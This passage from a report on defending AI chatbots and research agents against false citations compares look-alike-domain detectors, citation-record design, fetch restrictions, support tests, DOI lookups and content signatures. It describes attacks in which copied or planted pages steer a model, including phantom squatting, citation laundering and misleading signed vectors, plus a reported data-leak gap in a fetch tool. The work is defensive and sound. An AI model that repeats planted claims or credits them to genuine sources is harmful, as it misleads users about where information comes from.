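Catching every look-alike would barely change the share of alerts that are correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1.2%, GPT-5's rate with InjectDefuser, would raise that share to 29%. Raising it to half would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. This is why DomainLynx could have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong in most of its alerts.

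This problem is hard to see in the test by Luo and colleagues because about a fifth of the addresses in it were malicious. At a false-alarm rate of 36%, the detector in the illustration would flag about 355 genuine sites along with five look-alikes.

Checking addresses against an exact list of known genuine domains first greatly reduces false alarms. If the list clears 900 of the genuine addresses, the detector can wrongly flag only the remaining 95. It then produces 4.75 false alarms, and 51% of its alerts are correct. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the remaining sites are likely to be obscure ones, which are harder for detectors to classify.

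### When to block, warn or ask a person

Blocking makes sense when losing a genuine page would do little harm or trusting a false one could do a lot. If a search returns 20 pages on a historical event, the system can usually do without one of them. For a bank's login page, the system should block any name that has the same skeleton as the bank's domain but a different spelling, unless there is good evidence that the bank owns it.

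A warning is better when the suspicious page may be the only source, as with a small shop whose name resembles a larger company's. It should show both domains so that readers can compare them. But if only 9% of alerts are correct, readers will see about ten mistaken warnings for every useful one and may start to ignore all of them.

The model's own confidence is a poor basis for choosing between these responses. Infoblox found that with enough randomness in its model's settings, a domain's score could often vary by up to 3 points on a 10-point scale. The model gave paioaltonetworks.tech, an imitation of a security company's site, only 6 out of 10 and suggested it might be legitimate. A rule that blocked domains scoring 7 or more would have let it through.

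Human review suits lasting decisions, such as adding a domain to an allowlist. At five minutes each, the 55 alerts in the illustration would take more than four and a half hours to review, which is manageable for someone maintaining a list but too long for a chatbot user to wait. A live system can leave the suspicious page out of the current answer and send the domain to a reviewer, whose decision will apply to later questions.

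## Which defences stop a false source from being cited as a real one?

No single defence stops every kind of false citation. Software can prevent invented addresses by taking each cited address from the search results, and the major chatbots mostly cite addresses their searches returned. A copied page is harder to stop because its address works and the page contains the claim. The most direct check is to look for the claim on the publisher's own domain, but there appears to be no published test of how well that works.

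### Five ways a citation can mislead

The US research organisation MITRE keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI. Its entry *Citations* lists three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation to material the attacker provided. A related entry, *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, also covers links and the metadata of retrieved documents.

Choosing a defence takes a slightly finer division. Suppose a safety agency at example.com has recalled all heaters of one model made before 2024.

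- Invented address. The answer cites a page on example.com that never existed.
- Unsupported claim. The answer cites the agency's real recall page for something that is not on it.
- Copied page. The answer credits the agency but links to exampel.test, where an attacker has copied the notice and changed 2024 to 2020.
- Misquoted authority. The answer cites blog.test, whose author wrongly reports that the agency's recall stops at 2020.
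- Misleading link text. The reader sees "example.com", but the link leads to attacker.test.

The first two often happen without an attacker. In the table, "partly" means that the defence works only under conditions explained below.

| Defence | Invented address | Unsupported claim | Copied page | Misquoted authority | Misleading link text | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation built from the search record | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Deployed |
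| Fetching only supplied addresses | Partly | No | No | No | No | Deployed |
| Display of the registrable domain | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Deployed in places |
| Test of whether the page supports the claim | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Mainly research |
| Retrieval of the publisher's original | Partly | Partly | Yes, with the right domain | Yes, with the right domain | No | Proposal, using deployed parts |
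| DOI lookup, for academic papers | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Tools available |
| Cryptographic signature | No | No | Partly | No | No | Standard available |

### Citations built from search records

A model that types out an address can get it wrong. Software can avoid this by keeping the address out of the model's hands:

1. The search returns several pages, and the software stores each page's address, title and text under a number.
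2. The model reads the numbered texts and puts a number beside each claim.
3. The software looks up the number and inserts the stored address. If the number is not in the record, it inserts no link.

The model can still choose the wrong number, which produces a real page that does not support the claim.

Anthropic and OpenAI both return citations as separate fields attached to the text. Anthropic does not count the address, title or quoted passage as tokens, which suggests that software fills them in. For fetched pages, developers can turn on citations that give the exact start and end of the quoted passage, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a research agent, whose writing component receives a numbered list of verified addresses.

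A model may also write an address in its ordinary text. If the interface turns that address into a link, the link bypasses the record, so the software should make links only from addresses it has stored.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues measured where the web addresses that chatbots cite come from. They collected 171,264 conversations with four chatbots from 613 users who donated them, and compared the addresses in each answer with those the search had returned.

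| Chatbot | Addresses cited | From search results | Invented, among those from search | Invented, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 168,510 | 94.7% | 2.0% | 1.0% (87 of 8,930) |
| Claude | 5,668 | 95.4% | 1.1% | 3.1% (8 of 259) |
| Grok | 1,950 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0 of 7 |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 100% | 1.7% | None cited |

DeepSeek's 100% was inevitable, because its records attach citations only to search results.

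The fourth column looks odd because a model cannot have made up an address that the search gave it, but the definition of an invented address probably explains this. An address counted as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. A real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would also count. Only 87 of ChatGPT's citations (0.05%) met this definition and came from outside the search results.

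Between 86% and 92% of the citations from search in the study were "valid", meaning only that the page could be reached. A working copy at exampel.test would also count as valid, so these figures don't show that the cited sites were genuine rather than look-alikes.

Older systems seem to have invented more addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, introduced the definition that Amani and colleagues used. They found rates from 3.0% to 13.3% across ten models and research agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest. They used long research questions instead of everyday conversations, so the newer systems may have improved less than the figures suggest.

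Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a tool that a model can call to check its own links. The tool requests the page and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. The model then replaces the bad addresses. On 435 questions, this cut the share of broken addresses from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also gives GPT-5.1 a final rate of 1.8% invented addresses, which is inconsistent with the 0.6% figure because every invented address is by definition broken. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already been flagged.

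A tool that checks whether a cited address is live can miss phantom squatting. Once an attacker registers a domain that models tend to invent, the address loads and the tool reports it as live.

### Fetching only addresses already supplied

Anthropic handles that case better by letting its fetch tool open only addresses already in the conversation, although the rule's main purpose is to stop a model from leaking data through an address. If a model invents example-billing.test and an attacker already owns it, the tool won't open the page. But if the model prints the address in its answer and the user pastes it back to ask for a summary, the tool will open the page because the user supplied the address.

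The fetch rule restricts only where an address may come from, so it does not stop the tool from opening the copy at exampel.test once a search has returned it. A developer who is worried about copies also needs an allowlist, which limits the domains the tool may open. In July 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reported a gap in the fetch rule that Anthropic has since closed.

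OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research check an address before an agent opens it automatically. They look for that exact address in an index of public pages, built by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. If the address is missing, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning that displays the address.

A newly registered phantom domain would probably fail the test until the crawler found it, but an already indexed copy of a genuine site would pass. OpenAI says the check does not establish whether a page's content is trustworthy. Some publishers also ask OpenAI not to catalogue their pages, and OpenAI then asks users to confirm every link to them. A genuine site could therefore trigger a warning while an indexed copy of it does not.

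### Showing where a link goes

Link text is as easy to fake as a page title, because the model or the page's author writes it.

An interface can take the label from the address instead. The software extracts the registrable domain from the host name and displays it beside the claim, so the reader sees attacker.test whatever the link text is. For a homograph, the software should show the encoded xn-- form.

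OpenAI requires developers to display citations as prominent, clickable links, but its guide does not tell them to show the registrable domain. Adding the domain would take little work and would completely expose a misleading link. It would also help somewhat with misquotation, since a reader who sees blog.test knows that the agency did not write the page.

Showing the registrable domain beside a citation helps less when the fake is a good copy, because the reader has to know that the agency uses example.com and not example-safety.test, and many readers won't. It can also mislead readers when the fake page is on a hosting service. The registrable domain of a fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites was google.com, which looks more trustworthy than the full address would. No published study appears to measure how often chatbot users notice a wrong domain beside a citation.

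### Testing whether the page supports the claim

A support test compares an answer with the pages it cites. Software splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citation and downloads the cited page. A second model then checks whether the page supports the claim.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran such a test on reports by 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 76.8%, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%.

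When the models were allowed to do more research, with a limit of 150 tool calls instead of 2, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and stayed on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed a problem.

Some of these failures may come from the method, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the model may have meant it for only the last one. But human raters found the same problem in an earlier study of four search engines, described in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), where about a quarter of citations did not support their statements.

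A support test helps catch careless citations, but it can favour the fake page over the real one when somebody has copied and altered a page. Suppose the model has read the altered recall notice and writes: "The safety agency says the recall covers heaters made before 2020." The table compares the two pages it might cite.

| Check | Agency's page on example.com | Copy on exampel.test |
|---|---|---|
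| Does the link work? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the page about the recall? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the page support the claim? | No, the date is 2024 | Yes, the date is 2020 |
| Does the agency own the domain? | Yes | No |

The copy passes the support test because it contains the claim, and it also carries the agency's name. The genuine page fails the test. Only the question in the last row exposes the copy, and support tests normally omit it. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives its judging model fairly typical instructions to use only the supplied text and assess "factual entailment, not writing quality or source authority". These instructions are sensible for teaching a model to report its sources accurately, but a judge following them would accept the copy.

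The misquoting blog passes for the same reason, since its author really did write that the recall stops at 2020.

A test could also compare the page with what a model already knows. Mochizuki and Noguchi describe TrustRAG, a method that groups similar documents and checks them against the model's knowledge to find malicious ones. This might catch a copy that contradicts a well-known fact, but it would not help with a recall the agency announced last week.

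### When the credit goes to a genuine page

An attacker can also get a false claim credited to a page the attacker never altered. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, calls this citation laundering. The attacker controls one of the three sources the model receives. That source states a false answer in the style of an encyclopedia and adds that one of the genuine sources confirms it. The attack succeeds if the model repeats the false answer and cites the genuine source.

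Attackers could get a model to accept a false answer much more easily than they could control which source it cited. With the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, wrong answers rose from 1% to 68%, but only 13% of answers were wrong and also cited the genuine source the attacker had chosen. That fell to 5% when Guo counted only cases in which the attacker's text had the most influence on the answer. Gemma-4-E4B was far more vulnerable, with a rate of 64% without this restriction.

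The set-up favoured the attacker in one respect. Guo assumes that the attacker cannot reorder the sources, but the main results come from tests that placed the genuine source in the position the model cited most often. All six models were small and had downloadable weights, so the rates may not apply to commercial chatbots.

A support test does help against laundered citations, because the genuine page does not contain the false claim. Guo's test rejected most of them, but it also rejected 59% of the citations in normal answers, often at sentences such as "this information is from source 2", which contain no fact to check. Guo also objects that the test cannot show which source caused the false answer. That matters for finding the attacker's page, but software can remove an unsupported citation without identifying that source.

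As an alternative, Guo proposes running the model again with each source left out in turn, which takes four runs for three sources. If the answer depends most on a source other than the cited one, the software discards that source and asks for a new answer. This cut laundering from 13% to 7%, with false alarms on 15.2% of answers with citations. On two models that cite more readily, the method either caught nothing or raised false alarms on 28% to 45% of answers, depending on the threshold.

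Even a perfect version would approve the copied recall notice. The answer cites exampel.test, and exampel.test really did determine the answer.

### Going back to the original publisher

The weakness of the support test is that it trusts the page it is given. A system can instead look for the claim where the publisher would have put it:

1. Identify the publisher that the answer credits.
2. Look up the publisher's domain in a list that does not depend on the retrieved page.
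3. Search only that domain.
4. Compare the original passage with the claim.
5. Cite the original if it supports the claim. Otherwise, remove the credit and treat the first page as suspect.

In the heater case, the search finds the date 2024 on example.com, which exposes both the copy and the misquoting blog. A search for a fake article from the Doppelganger campaign would find no match on the real newspaper's site.

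Developers can check a publisher with existing search tools. Anthropic and OpenAI both let them restrict a search to chosen domains. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, so checking one publisher costs about one cent plus the cost of processing the text. Neither company's search guide describes an automatic version of this check.

The second step is the difficult one. If the system asks a model for the domain, the model may invent one, and if the system takes the domain from the retrieved page, it gets the attacker's. A maintained list or registration records are safer. Some publishers, such as Russell & Bromley after it closed, have no site of their own.

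A failed search for the original does not prove that the page is fake. The publisher may have deleted the original, or the search engine may not have indexed it. Many sites also block automated visitors. In one part of their study, Rao and colleagues received an "access forbidden" response from 6.6% to 17.0% of cited addresses, depending on the model, mostly at academic publishers. If the system can't find the original, it can still accurately name the site it read, for example by writing "according to blog.test" rather than "according to the safety agency".

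Evidence on how well these defences work is missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, finds that no benchmark tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### Looking up a DOI

DOIs (digital object identifiers) partly solve the problem of finding the original of an academic paper. A DOI is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a document, along with the document's title, authors and current web address. Software can look up the code, compare the registered details with the citation, and follow the registered address instead of the one from the search.

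A citation check must compare the reference's details with the paper its DOI identifies, because a working DOI proves little by itself. Fabricated references sometimes contain a real identifier that belongs to an unrelated paper (*Hallucination Detector*, 2026). Models are also bad at copying DOIs. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a study of 931 papers in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate part of a generated reference.

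When the DOI is missing or wrong, a tool can search for the title. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a tool that queries three scholarly databases. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested that tool and four others on 104 references, 33 of which had problems such as a wrong title or DOI.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
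|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. The causes include errors in reading PDF files and gaps in the databases. All the references came from three documents, so the ranking could easily change with a larger sample.

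In published work, false alarms like these would far outnumber the correct ones. An audit in *The Lancet*, which Badalova and Mayr summarise, found 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million checkable ones, or one in 24,000. The share of biomedical papers containing a fabricated reference is rising quickly, though, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. An unedited chatbot draft would presumably contain many more fabricated references than a published paper.

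A DOI lookup helps against a hijacked journal if the fake site displays a genuine paper, because the DOI leads back to the real publisher. It helps less with a paper that exists only on the fake site. That paper may have no DOI, but many genuine papers also lack one, so a missing DOI doesn't prove that a paper is fake. If the fraudsters register a DOI, its record will contain whatever details they entered.

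### Signing the content

A cryptographic signature ties a text to whoever holds a secret key. The publisher's software computes a short code from the article, signs it with the key and attaches the signature. Anyone can then check the signature against the publisher's certificate, and the check fails if even one word has changed.

The best-known standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition, which calls its signed records Content Credentials. The standard first covered images and video. Version 2.4 also covers text, and a publisher can embed the record in invisible characters, comment blocks or elements of a web page's code, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The publisher can also store the record outside the file (C2PA). Retrieval software often keeps only a page's visible text, so it would have to check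 the signature before discarding the rest.

Suppose the safety agency signs its recall notices. The attacker who copies one has three choices:

- Change the date and leave the agency's signature in place. The check fails.
- Change the date and delete the signature. The copy then looks like any other unsigned page.
- Change the date and sign the copy with a different key. The signature is valid, but it belongs to the owner of exampel.test.

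The easiest option for an attacker is to leave a fake notice unsigned, which works unless the system knows that the agency signs every notice. The attacker could also sign it with another key, which works unless the system knows which signer to expect. C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust on the signer's identity, so in practice an operator needs a list of approved signers. This list is also an allowlist, but a system using it would still reject an altered notice if an attacker broke into the agency's website without getting its signing key.

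A valid signature does not make the text true, since an agency can sign a notice that contains a mistake. C2PA (2025) declines to judge whether a file's recorded history is accurate, and *Beyond the Document* (2026) makes the same point about signed statements in general.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes a less obvious problem in signed collections of documents for offline search. Each passage comes with a vector, a list of numbers that the search uses to match it to questions. An insider with a valid key can attach a misleading vector to a harmless passage without invalidating the signature, so that the passage appears in answers where it doesn't belong. The paper proposes recomputing each vector from its text and rejecting any stored vector that differs.

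There appears to be no published trial of signed web text in a chatbot or AI search engine.

### What to do when a check fails

Removing a bad citation can leave the false claim in the answer. Amani and colleagues found that, depending on the system and setting, 14% to 53% of claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. If software removes the link to exampel.test but leaves the sentence about 2020, the reader still gets the wrong date and can no longer see where it came from.

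Removing the page from the model's context and generating the answer again is safer. When Guo did this with the most influential source, it restored the correct answer in about 40% of flagged cases. If an agent takes notes as it reads, the software would also have to remove its notes on that page.
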